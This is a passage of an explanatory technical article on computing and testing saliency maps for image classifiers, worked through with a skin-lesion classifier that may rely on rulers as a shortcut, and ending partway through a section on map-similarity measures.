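# Saliency maps and concept scores for image classifiers: how to compute them and how to test them

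## What it means to explain an image classifier's decision

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, called classes. Developers give the program many labeled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers mostly match the labels. Most image classifiers today are neural networks with so many weights that reading them does not reveal why a particular picture got a particular label. Explanation methods are attempts to recover that reason.

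The running example in what follows is a clinic's classifier that labels close-up photographs of skin lesions as either melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or benign. The practical question is whether the classifier relies on the lesion or on a ruler or pen mark beside it.

The ruler is suspect because clinicians measure the lesions that worry them, as Attia and Mukherjee (2026) point out in *CAMEO*, so rulers appear more often next to cancers even though a ruler has nothing to do with how a cancer looks. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) examined the 25,331 images of ISIC 2019, a large public collection of skin-lesion photographs, and found ruler marks in 3,445 (about 14%) and surgical ink in 621. Software first detected the ruler marks and annotators corrected the results where they saw a need, so the ruler count is probably a little rough.

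A feature of this kind is called a shortcut. It predicts the label in the data, but the developers did not mean the model to learn it. According to *S²COPE* (2026), coloured calibration patches are associated with benign lesions in the ISIC photographs, so a classifier that had learned to rely on the patches could miss a cancer, whereas reliance on rulers would tend to produce false alarms. Shortcuts also occur in other branches of medical imaging. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists chest drains and side markers in X-rays, the hospital where an X-ray was taken, the make of an MRI scanner, and cues too subtle for people to notice.

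Ordinary accuracy testing does not show which cues a classifier relies on. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), separates the "what" of a prediction (whether the answer is right) from the "how" (which cues produced it). Its example is a car classifier that responds to the highway in the background. As long as the test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, the cars are still on highways and accuracy stays high. The failure shows up when the classifier is given a photograph of a car in a field. Similarly, a melanoma classifier that depends on rulers can score well on an archive where many images contain rulers and then do badly in a clinic that does not use them.

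### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers. The network that Attia and Mukherjee use takes images of 380 by 380 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so each photograph of a lesion is 433,200 numbers.

These numbers pass through a series of layers. A layer is a group of simple arithmetic units, each of which combines numbers from earlier in the network into a new one. The value a unit takes for a given image is its activation, and all the activations of one layer, listed in order, form a vector. In a convolutional network, the most common design for images, many units act as filters, each responding to a particular small pattern wherever it occurs in the picture. *What is AI?* (Du-Harpur, Watt and colleagues, 2020), a review for dermatologists, describes later filters as building on earlier ones to represent larger and more abstract features.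 It adds that these features could in principle resemble the signs clinicians look for but in practice probably differ from them, which is part of why explanations are needed.

The last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit. The standard way to turn logits into probabilities is to raise the number e to the power of each logit and divide each result by the sum of all the results. The label is usually the class with the highest probability. A clinic may instead set its own threshold for melanoma, since a low threshold catches more cancers but also leads to more biopsies of benign moles. Explanation methods often work on the logit rather than the probability, because a fall in the benign logit alone can raise the probability of melanoma.

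### What a gradient is

The whole calculation fits into an image with two pixels. Each pixel has a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Pixel x₁ lies on the lesion. Pixel x₂ lies next to it, where a clinician may or may not have stuck a white ruler. Classifier A gives every image a benign logit of 2 and computes the other logit as

melanoma logit = 1 − 2x₁ + 3x₂

A photo of a dark lesion (x₁ = 0.3) with a ruler beside it (x₂ = 0.9) has a melanoma logit of 1 − 0.6 + 2.7 = 3.1. This is higher than the benign logit of 2, so the classifier labels the photo melanoma, with a probability of 75%. If the same lesion is photographed against bare skin (x₂ = 0.5), the melanoma logit drops to 1 − 0.6 + 1.5 = 1.9, the probability of melanoma drops to just under 48%, and the label changes to benign.

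The gradient gives, for each input, the rate at which a score changes when that input changes slightly. If x₂ goes up by 0.01, the melanoma logit goes from 3.1 to 3.13, a rate of 3. If x₁ goes up by 0.01, the logit falls to 3.08, a rate of −2. The gradient for this image is therefore (−2, 3). The minus sign means that a brighter lesion lowers the melanoma score, and the larger second number means that the score is more sensitive to the ruler pixel than to the lesion pixel. For a full-sized photograph, the gradient has one rate for every pixel value. A saliency map is an image-sized array with an importance value for each pixel or region, and it can simply be a picture of these rates.

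Two things change when the model is a real network. In classifier A the gradient is just the pair of weights, the same for every image. A deep network is not linear, so its gradient differs from one photograph to the next. And a gradient describes small changes only. Sticking a ruler next to a lesion changes thousands of pixels by a large amount at once, and nothing guarantees that the rate for a tiny change predicts the effect of a big one. (One of the map methods, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a whole path of images for this reason.)

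### Present, decodable or used

Consider a second classifier, B, with the same benign logit of 2 and the formula

melanoma logit = 4 − 3x₁

On the photograph with the ruler, B and A give exactly the same answer.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Dark lesion with ruler (0.3, 0.9) | 3.1, melanoma | 3.1, melanoma |
| Same lesion, no ruler (0.3, 0.5) | 1.9, benign | 3.1, melanoma |
| Gradient of the melanoma logit | (−2, 3) | (−3, 0) |

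Both classifiers receive the ruler as part of the first photograph, but only A uses it, meaning that changing the ruler and nothing else changes A's score. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what the model uses, so a faithful explanation would mention the ruler for A but not for B.

People easily mistake a plausible map for a faithful one. A map that highlights the lesion looks right to a dermatologist, but if the classifier is A, the map hides the main problem. Attia and Mukherjee define a saliency map as an image whose bright regions are the evidence that the model used. Only a faithful map fits that definition. Whether a particular method produces faithful maps is an empirical question, and much of the research on saliency maps tries to answer it.

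A model can also carry information about a feature in one of its layers without using it. Suppose that A and B share a layer with two units, one holding the darkness of the lesion (a₁ = 1 − x₁) and the other the brightness of the spot next to it (a₂ = x₂). In terms of these activations, A computes −1 + 2a₁ + 3a₂ and B computes 1 + 3a₁ + 0a₂. In both models the ruler is decodable from the layer, which means that a simple calculation on the activations, here just reading a₂, shows whether there is a ruler. But B then multiplies a₂ by zero, so the ruler doesn't affect its output.

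Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *ICON decomposition* that a good deal of work on concepts in neural networks assumes that a network uses a concept because the concept can be decoded from it. They also describe a subtler error. Even if B's layer had no a₂ and encoded only the darkness of the lesion, an auditor could predict the ruler quite well from that layer when testing on photographs in which nearly every dark lesion came with a ruler. The classifier would then appear to use the ruler, although the result came only from the correlation in the auditor's photographs.

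The most direct evidence that a classifier uses a feature comes from changing only that feature and comparing the outputs. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) photographed the same lesions with and without surgical ink and found that the ink raised the melanoma scores of a classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. Auditors rarely have such pairs, because archives hold only one version of most photographs and somebody has to suspect the ink before collecting new ones. Saliency maps appeal to auditors because they require only the model and existing photographs.

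### One prediction or a whole class

The gradient (−2, 3) is a local explanation, meaning that it explains the model's prediction for one image and perhaps for others very close to it. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole class or dataset, such as "rulers raise the melanoma score in most melanoma photographs".

For classifier A the distinction hardly matters, because its gradient never changes. But another network might take rulers into account only when the lesion is pale and hard to judge. Its map for a dark lesion would show no use of the ruler, while its map for a pale lesion would show heavy use. Both maps would be faithful, but either one alone would give the wrong idea of the network. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) gives a similar example, in which the ears are brighter in the map of one cat photograph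 than in the map of another. The maps don't show how important ears are to the class "cat", so a person has to go through many pictures and form an impression.

The clinic's question is global because it is about the next thousand patients. A single photograph is useful mainly as a hint about how the model will classify their photographs.

### Three demands on an explanation

All this leads to three demands on an explanation that is supposed to settle the ruler question.

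*It must depend on the trained model.* A procedure that outlines everything with sharp edges would pick out the ruler's tick marks, but it would produce the same picture for A as for B, so an auditor couldn't use it to tell which of the two the clinic has bought. An explanation that stays the same whatever the model has learned is no evidence about the model. Dependence on the model isn't enough, though, because an explanation can change whenever the weights change and still misrepresent what the model uses.

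*The user must be able to ask about a concept of their own choosing.* A concept here is a property that a person can name, such as stripes or a ruler. A saliency map gives only locations, and the user has to name what the model detected there. If the bright region falls on a ruler's tick marks, the model may have learned to detect rulers, thin dark lines in general (including hairs), or the white strip behind the marks. An auditor who wants to know whether the model relies on rulers cannot find out from the map. Even when users can choose the concept, they cannot ask about a cue that nobody has thought of, and people do not notice some of the cues in medical images.

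*An explanation must yield a number that can be compared across classes and models.* The auditor wants to know whether rulers matter more for melanoma than for benign moles, and whether the new version of the classifier depends on them less than the old one. Raw gradients are poorly suited to these comparisons. Doubling both of classifier A's logits leaves every label unchanged, because the larger logit stays larger, but it changes the gradient from (−2, 3) to (−4, 6). Comparing raw gradients would therefore make the doubled model look twice as dependent on rulers.

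These demands emerged from research in 2017 and 2018. Kim and colleagues wanted a method that needs little expertise, adapts to any concept the user cares about, requires no retraining of the model, and sums up a whole class in a single quantitative measure. Comparing models is a natural extension of that last goal, and an auditor can hardly do without it. The demand that an explanation depend on the model comes from a 2018 finding by Adebayo and colleagues that networks with random weights can produce saliency maps similar to those of a trained network. Kim and colleagues shared this concern and proposed their own method, which scores a chosen concept using a direction in a layer's activations, as a remedy for the shortcomings of saliency maps.

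Someone who has to report on the clinic's classifier should first compute saliency maps and check that they change when the weights or the training labels are replaced by random ones. Both a pass and a fail on this check are easy to misread. The next two checks are whether a map stays stable when the prediction does, and whether the model uses the pixels that the map highlights. It is worth using a map to ask about rulers only after these checks. The last steps are to score the ruler directly as a concept, test whether that score can be trusted, and compare it with other measures of reliance.

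## How gradient-based saliency maps are computed

To compute a saliency map, a program needs the network's weights, one photograph and one class. It runs the photograph through the network and records every activation along with the logit of the chosen class. Then it uses backpropagation to work backwards from the logit, layer by layer, and calculate the logit's rate of change with respect to each pixel value. Training also uses backpropagation, so every deep-learning library includes it.

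The methods differ in how far back through the network they compute the gradient, what they multiply it by, and how many times they repeat the calculation. In the formulas below, f(x) is the logit of the chosen class for image x, and xᵢ is one of the image's pixel values.

### Plain gradient and gradient times input

The plain gradient is the simplest map:

mapᵢ = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) proposed using the gradient to find the areas of a photograph that matter for a given class. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain why this works in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*. Close to any one photograph, a network behaves approximately like a linear formula, f(x) ≈ w·x + b, and the gradient is the list of weights w. Classifier A is simple enough that its weights (−2, 3) can be read directly from its formula, and the gradient gives the equivalent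 weights for a network too complicated to read. A colour photograph has three gradient values per pixel, one for each colour channel, and the 2013 method keeps the one with the largest absolute value.

In a linear model, the product of a weight and an input is exactly what that input adds to the score. This is the reason for the second method:

mapᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

For the dark lesion with a ruler, classifier A gives −2 × 0.3 = −0.6 for the lesion pixel and 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 for the ruler pixel. Adding the formula's constant of 1 gives the melanoma logit of 3.1, so the map accounts for the whole score. In a deep network, the sum generally doesn't equal the logit.

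Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that the multiplication also has side effects. An edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none. A pixel with the value 0 always gets a score of 0, so the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier recognises the ball correctly. In skin photographs, the map likewise never highlights the black tick marks on a ruler, and it shows the darkest parts of a lesion only faintly.

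Both methods fail when a score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a one-input example:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

A ReLU, the function max(0, z), is very common in convolutional networks. It passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with 0. Suppose a classifier's score is 1 − max(0, 1 − x), where x is the amount of ruler in the photograph. The score rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2, the ruler accounts for the entire score, but the gradient is 0 because a slight change in x has no effect. This problem is called saturation. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) say in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that multiplying the gradient by the input can address it, but here the product is still 2 × 0 = 0.

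### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution is to measure the gradient at many points between a baseline x′ and the photograph x, rather than only at the photograph:

mapᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The number α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the photograph). With a black baseline, the images in between are dimmed copies of the photograph. The program computes the gradient for each copy, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the difference between the photograph and the baseline.

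In the saturation example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so its average is 0.5. The input differs from the baseline by 2, so the map value is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which equals the full change in the score.

A computer has to replace the integral with a finite number of steps. If it takes five equally spaced steps and evaluates the gradient at the end of each, it gets gradients of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 and a map value of 0.8. With 25 steps it gets 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues used between 20 and 300 gradient calculations per image, so the method costs that many times more than a plain gradient. Users can check whether they have taken enough steps, because the exact values must satisfy

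Σᵢ mapᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

The values in an integrated gradients map sum to the change in the score between the baseline and the image, a property called completeness. This follows from the chain rule. At each point on the straight path from the baseline to the image, the rate at which the score changes is the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's gradient times the difference between its values in the image and the baseline. Adding up these rates over the whole path gives the total change in the score. If the sum of a computed map differs noticeably from this total, the program needs to use more steps.

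### How the baseline changes the answer

The baseline is meant to represent the absence of information, but no image does this neutrally. The three rows below show how much the explanation depends on the choice of baseline for classifier A. All three are explanations of the same melanoma logit of 3.1 for the same photograph.

| Baseline | Lesion pixel | Ruler pixel | Sum | Logit minus baseline logit |
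|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | −0.6 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 3.1 − 1.0 |
| Plain skin (0.5, 0.5) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3.1 − 1.5 |
| White (1, 1) | 1.4 | −0.3 | 1.1 | 3.1 − 2.0 |

The lesion counts against melanoma when the baseline is black, because it is brighter than black and brightness lowers the score. It counts in favour when the baseline is plain skin, because it is darker than the skin. The white ruler dominates the first two maps but nearly disappears from the third, because it differs so little from the white baseline. An auditor who used the white baseline would probably conclude that classifier A does not rely on rulers.

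All the rows are correct, but they compare the photograph with different baselines. The plain-skin row comes closest to what the clinic wants to know, because without the ruler the photograph would show skin there. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image for object recognition because the prediction for it is close to zero. But black can be a poor baseline for skin photographs. The map is 0 wherever the photograph and the baseline have the same value, so with a black baseline the ruler's black tick marks get 0 even if the classifier depends on them entirely.

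Sarpong and Commey (2026) list the usual alternative baselines in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Two are a blurred copy of the photograph and the average training image, which is a uniform grey for ImageNet (a large collection of everyday photographs). A third method, expected gradients, uses many training images as baselines and averages the results. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that the map then adds up to the score minus the average score of the baselines. For the ruler question, one could use lesion photographs without rulers as the baselines.

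The choice of path also affects the map. Sarpong and Commey note that a network trained only on properly exposed photographs can have erratic gradients on nearly black ones. Some variants therefore change the path. Guided integrated gradients adapts it to the gradients along the way, and blur integrated gradients goes from a blurred image to a sharp one.

### The axioms, and what completeness leaves open

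Sundararajan and colleagues argued for their method from axioms, meaning properties that any reasonable method ought to have. They had tried to think of an experiment instead, but found that none could separate a badly behaved method from a badly behaved model or from damage done to the test images. They claim these properties for integrated gradients:

- Sensitivity (a): if the photograph and the baseline differ in one input only and their scores differ, that input gets a value other than 0. The plain gradient violates this in the saturation example.
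- Sensitivity (b): an input that never affects the score gets 0. Classifier B's map is therefore 0 at the ruler pixel, whatever the baseline.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every possible input get the same map, even if their internal wiring differs.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two networks, its map is the same weighted sum of their maps.
- Completeness, as above.
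- Symmetry preservation: two inputs that play interchangeable roles in the function, and have equal values in the photograph and in the baseline, get equal values in the map.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) discusses a further property, affine scale invariance. If someone stores brightness as 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 and adjusts the model to match, the integrated gradients map stays the same, whereas the plain gradient shrinks by a factor of 255.

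Integrated gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the photograph, but many other paths are possible, and each gives a different map. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that among single paths, only the straight line always preserves symmetry. The proof does not cover averages over several paths. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input along the whole line. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages over all orders, gives each input half. It also satisfies the axioms, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer to the other seems "somewhat subjective". *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derives integrated gradients from several other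 sets of axioms. This strengthens the case that it is a natural choice, but Sarpong and Commey observe that each such proof starts by restricting which kinds of method are eligible.

Completeness is the most useful of the properties in practice because it puts the values in units of the logit. A value of 1.2 at the ruler means 1.2 points of logit. An auditor can add up the values of all pixels on the ruler and compare the total with that of the rest of the photograph, which the plain gradient doesn't allow.

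But completeness is a single equation, which fixes the sum of the attributions and leaves open how that sum is divided among the pixels. A 380 by 380 color photograph has 433,200 unknowns, one for each color channel of each pixel. A map that assigned the entire change in the score to one corner pixel would satisfy the equation, and so would the map from any other smooth path.

Nor does a region's total predict what would happen if the region were absent. Consider f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), an example from Sarpong and Commey. With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input 0.5. Yet setting either of them to 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0, twice what its map value suggests. With the baseline (1, 0) the map becomes (0, 1), which does match the effect of removing x₂. If a classifier counted a ruler only in combination with a dark lesion, the ruler's share of the map could understate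 its effect in the same way. Wang and colleagues call the axioms necessary and desirable but warn that they may not be enough to make an explanation meaningful. (An impossibility theorem sets further limits on methods that satisfy completeness and linearity.)

### SmoothGrad

Plain gradient maps tend to look like television static with a vague shape in it. Smilkov and colleagues considered the possibility that the static is real and the network does depend on scattered pixels. Their own guess was that the gradient fluctuates rapidly from one image to the next. To check, they moved from a photograph to a slightly noisy copy that looked identical to a person, and found that the rates for a single pixel changed considerably on the way. If so, an average over the neighbourhood should be more informative than the value at one point:

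map = (1/n) × Σ ∂f(x + noise)/∂x

The program makes n copies of the photograph, adds different random noise to each, computes a gradient map for every copy and averages the maps. The noise follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues got good results when σ was 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. More noise makes the map smoother but less specific to the photograph, because the map averages gradients over a wider range of nearby images.

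Noise of this size pushes some pixels out of the valid range. For a ruler pixel with brightness 0.9 and σ = 0.15, about a quarter of the noisy values are above 1, the maximum valid brightness. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to out-of-range samples and reports that the proportion of such samples can be as high as 12.6%.

SmoothGrad does little about saturation. At x = 2 in the earlier example, a noise sample with σ = 0.2 would have to fall five standard deviations below the mean to reach a point where the gradient isn't 0. Smilkov and colleagues also applied their averaging to integrated gradients, which deals with both problems but takes more computation. They compared maps by eye for 200 images and judged SmoothGrad's more coherent than those of the plain gradient and integrated gradients. They acknowledged that they had no correct answers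 to compare the maps with.

The original formula averages the gradients with their signs. Sarpong and Commey instead take absolute values before averaging, and then show the drawbacks of doing so. Apart from sampling error, the signed average is exactly the gradient of a smoothed model whose score for a photograph is the original network's average score over all noisy copies. This is because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients.

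If the absolute values of the gradients are averaged instead, the resulting map may not be the gradient of any smoothed version of the model. For example, let f(x) = |x − 0.5|, which has slope −1 to the left of 0.5 and +1 to the right. At x = 0.5, half of the noisy copies have a gradient of −1 and half have +1. Their signed average is 0, which is the correct slope because smoothing f with symmetric noise always gives a slope of 0 at that point. The average of their absolute values is 1, as it is at every other x.

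A user who wants an unsigned map should average the gradients first and take absolute values afterwards. If the gradient at an unimportant pixel fluctuates around 0 with standard deviation s, the signed average shrinks towards 0 as the number of copies grows. The average absolute value settles near 0.8s (for normally distributed fluctuations), so the pixel continues to look important.

### Guided backpropagation

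*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced guided backpropagation and found that it gives cleaner pictures than an older technique, the deconvolutional network. It changes the rule for passing backwards through a ReLU. Normally the backward signal passes if the unit was active, that is, if its input was positive. Guided backpropagation also requires the signal itself to be positive:

signal passed on = signal received, if the unit was active and the signal is positive; otherwise 0

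The method aims to keep only evidence for the class. According to *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), which uses a variant of the method, a pixel stands out only if it is connected to the output by a path of active units with positive rates at every step. Most pixels fail this condition, so the map is sparse and crisp.

Guided backpropagation does not return the classifier's gradient, and its result can even have the wrong sign. Suppose that two units both compute max(0, x) and that the logit is 2 times the first minus 3 times the second. At x = 1 the logit's gradient is 2 − 3 = −1, so increasing x lowers the score. Guided backpropagation sets the negative signal to 0, keeps the positive one and returns +2. The same function can be written with a single unit, as −max(0, x). The only backward signal is then negative, so the map is 0. The two networks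 give identical outputs for every input but get different maps, which violates implementation invariance. Wang and colleagues see the inability to show negative influence as a clear drawback. Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation tests point to a more serious one, since the maps barely change when random weights replace the trained ones.

### Grad-CAM, and when it is exact

The methods so far go all the way back to the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stop at the last convolutional layer. They expect the units there to respond to large, meaningful patterns such as parts of objects, while the layer still keeps track of where in the picture each pattern is. Its activations form a stack of small grids, one for each filter, and each grid is a channel. Writing Aₖ(p) for the activation of channel k at grid position p, the method has two steps:

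weightₖ = average over all positions p of ∂f/∂Aₖ(p)

map(p) = max(0, Σₖ weightₖ × Aₖ(p))

The first step measures how much the class score depends on each channel as a whole. The second uses these measurements as weights, computes a weighted sum of the channels, and sets negative totals to zero, because Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to see only what supports the class. An auditor who wants the evidence for "benign" has to compute a separate map for that class. Finally, the program enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph. In the original paper's networks, the grid had 14 by 14 cells. Each cell would be about 27 pixels wide on a 380-pixel photograph, which is fine enough to locate a ruler but too coarse to distinguish its tick marks from the strip behind them.

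Averaging the gradients in the first step of Grad-CAM can hide what individual positions contribute. For example, a layer with one channel and two positions might have activations (3, 1) and gradients (1, −1). If the logit is a weighted sum of these activations, the first position raises it by 3 × 1 = 3 and the second lowers it by 1 × 1 = 1. But the average gradient is 0, so the channel's weight is 0 and the map is empty.

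It can also highlight a position that has no influence. Suppose the first position is the lesion and the second is the ruler, the activations are the same as before, and the gradients are (2, 0). The logit doesn't depend on the ruler position, but the average gradient is 1, so the map is (3, 1) and the ruler lights up a third as brightly as the lesion. An auditor would wrongly suspect that the classifier uses the ruler as a shortcut.

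Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this problem and proposed leaving out the averaging:

map(p) = Σₖ Aₖ(p) × ∂f/∂Aₖ(p)

HiResCAM is gradient times input, applied to the last convolutional layer instead of the photograph. If a single fully connected layer (a weighted sum of all the activations) connects that layer to the logits, the HiResCAM values are the terms that the network adds to a constant to get the logit.

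Grad-CAM is exact in a narrower but common case. Many networks average each channel over all positions and then apply one fully connected layer. Every position in a channel then has the same gradient, so averaging the gradients changes nothing, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map up to a constant factor. Draelos and Carin list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets among these networks, so their criticism doesn't apply to a clinic that uses a standard ResNet and takes the map from its last convolutional layer. It does apply to maps from earlier layers, which a user might choose for a finer grid. Selvaraju and colleagues found that these maps also separate the classes less well. For networks that end in several fully connected layers, neither method is guaranteed to be exact. "Exact" also refers only to grid cells, and an activation in one cell can depend on a larger area of the photograph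 than the cell covers after enlargement.

To measure how far the two methods diverge, Draelos and Carin altered a ResNet and a DenseNet so that they no longer averaged over positions. On everyday photographs of 20 kinds of object, Grad-CAM's average distance from the locations used ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's was 0 by construction, because in these networks the locations used are the HiResCAM values. In a second experiment, crowd workers compared pairs of maps. For 18 of the 20 kinds of object, they more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be the one focused on the object, even though it was further from the locations the network used. In chest scans, Grad-CAM gave the impression that a network had used the heart or the body wall to detect lung abnormalities, whereas HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

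Selvaraju and colleagues designed Guided Grad-CAM to add fine detail to Grad-CAM. It enlarges the Grad-CAM map and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the product for "tiger cat" shows the cat's stripes and leaves out the dog. Grad-CAM provides only the rough location, so all the detail comes from guided backpropagation, including its distortions. Adebayo and colleagues found that the combined map fails their randomisation tests too.

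### Choosing a score and a colour scale

Any of these methods can start from the logit or from the probability. Selvaraju and colleagues use the logit, Sundararajan and colleagues define their method for an output between 0 and 1, and Wang and colleagues allow both. The choice can determine whether a map reveals the ruler's effect on the label. If a ruler raises the melanoma logit and the benign logit by 3 each, the probabilities and the label stay the same, but a map of the melanoma logit highlights the ruler. If a ruler only lowers the benign logit, it makes the melanoma label more likely but doesn't appear in the melanoma logit's map.

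A map of the probability avoids both mistakes but reintroduces saturation. With two classes, the gradient of the melanoma probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the two logits. This factor is 0.19 at p = 0.75 and 0.001 at p = 0.999, so the gradient of p nearly vanishes when the classifier is very confident. For a two-class classifier, the melanoma logit minus the benign logit is probably the best quantity to explain, because it determines the label (or the decision, if a clinic sets its own threshold) and doesn't flatten out merely because the classifier is confident.

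The user then has to turn the numbers into colours. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer maps for ImageNet photographs by using absolute values, possibly because the sign depends on the background. A dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one have gradients of opposite sign. On handwritten digits, which are always white on black, the sign was informative. An auditor should keep the sign where possible, since absolute values cannot show whether the ruler pushes the score towards melanoma or away from it. With integrated gradients, adding a pixel's three colour values preserves completeness, but taking the largest does not.

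A few extreme values can make the rest of a map look black, so Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile. Most programs also rescale each map so that its largest value gets the brightest colour. Adebayo and colleagues rescaled theirs to run from −1 to 1 and acknowledged that this hides completeness, but thought it didn't affect how people perceive the picture. Rescaling each map separately is reasonable for a single photograph but misleading when comparing several. A ruler with an attribution of 0.02 logits and one with an attribution of 2 logits look equally bright if each is the largest value on its own map. Comparing photographs requires either one colour scale for all of them or the numbers themselves.

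### Which methods are in use in 2025 and 2026

The older methods are still used. Sarpong and Commey, whose literature search ran until April 2025, call integrated gradients the most widely used path-based method. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare their own methods with others, including the plain gradient and a variant of integrated gradients. They say that gradient-based maps take little computation but do not directly measure a region's causal effect on the output. Their own methods cover parts of the image and record how the score changes, which takes many runs of the network but no access to its weights.

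The models that Gu and colleagues tested include two versions of CLIP, a network that matches images with text, and one of these is a vision transformer. This type of network cuts the image into square patches and exchanges information between them in every layer, with attention weights setting how much each patch takes from every other. The plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad work on it without modification because they only need the gradient at the pixels. Guided backpropagation is harder to apply because its special rule is for ReLUs, and most vision transformers use a smoother function.

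Grad-CAM needs a grid, which the user of a vision transformer can make by arranging the patch vectors by their position in the image. Many vision transformers compute the logits only from one extra vector, the class token, so the gradient at the last layer's patch outputs is 0 and the map is empty. The user then has to choose an earlier layer. The guarantee for HiResCAM covers only convolutional networks. Gu and colleagues also used Grad-ECLIP, a gradient-based method for CLIP.

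Sarpong and Commey name two methods as standard for transformers. Transformer relevance propagation passes the class score backwards through the attention and other layers, keeping the total the same at each layer. Attention rollout averages each layer's table of attention weights with the identity matrix (which represents each patch keeping its own information) and multiplies the results across layers. This calculation doesn't use the class score, so a photograph's rollout map is the same for melanoma and benign, and it cannot show which of the two a ruler in the photograph supports.

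## Testing whether a map depends on what the model learned

When a saliency map outlines a ruler and the border of a lesion, an auditor cannot tell from the picture whether the outline comes from the classifier or just from the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two randomisation tests to find out. Both compare the trained classifier's map with the map of a network that has the same design but has learned nothing useful about the task. In the first test, random numbers replace the trained weights, and in the second, the network is trained on the same photographs with shuffled labels. If the map stays the same, it does not depend on anything the classifier learned about melanoma.

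### Randomising the weights

In cascading randomisation, the auditor computes maps for a set of photographs with the trained classifier, then replaces the last layer's weights with random numbers and computes the maps again for the same photographs and the same class. The auditor repeats this with the layer below randomised as well, and so on down to the first layer. The test starts at the last layer because that layer determines what each class's logit responds to. Once it is random, the melanoma logit is an arbitrary mixture of whatever the lower layers detect, so its map ought to change at the first step.

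A second version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others unchanged. It shows which layers a map depends on.

The test on classifier A replaces its weights −2 and 3 with the random numbers 1 and −0.5, which changes the plain gradient map from (−2, 3) to (1, −0.5).

Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, randomising it in 17 stages. They also tested small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes). Some were convolutional, and others were multi-layer perceptrons, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. They drew the new weights from a normal distribution with the extremes cut off, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

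### Permuting the labels

The second test needs the training photographs and a new round of training. The auditor permutes the labels so that they are unrelated to the photographs' content, then trains the network until it reproduces nearly all of them. Adebayo and colleagues required more than 95% accuracy on the training set. A network can reach that accuracy only by memorising the labels, and it does no better than guessing on new pictures. The auditor then compares this network's maps with those of the properly trained network on the same test photographs.

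In the clinic's case, permuting the training labels would break the link between rulers and melanoma. If the map for a classifier trained on the permuted labels highlighted the ruler just as before, the highlighting could not be evidence that the original classifier had learned this link.

A reviewer for NIPS 2018, the machine-learning conference where the paper appeared, was not fully convinced, because the features that help to classify an image might also help to memorise it. A network memorising thousands of lesion photographs could well use the position of the ruler in each one. The test is also harder to run than the first one, and Adebayo and colleagues ran it only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. A clinic that has bought a finished classifier usually doesn't have the training data the test needs, but it can still randomise the weights if the supplier provides them.

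### Measuring how similar two maps are

Adebayo and colleagues used four measures of similarity. Two of them are rank correlations, which sort the pixels of each map by value and compare the two orders. For n pixels without ties,

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a pixel's ranks in the two maps. The result is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. The signed version uses the values as they are, and the absolute version drops the minus signs first.

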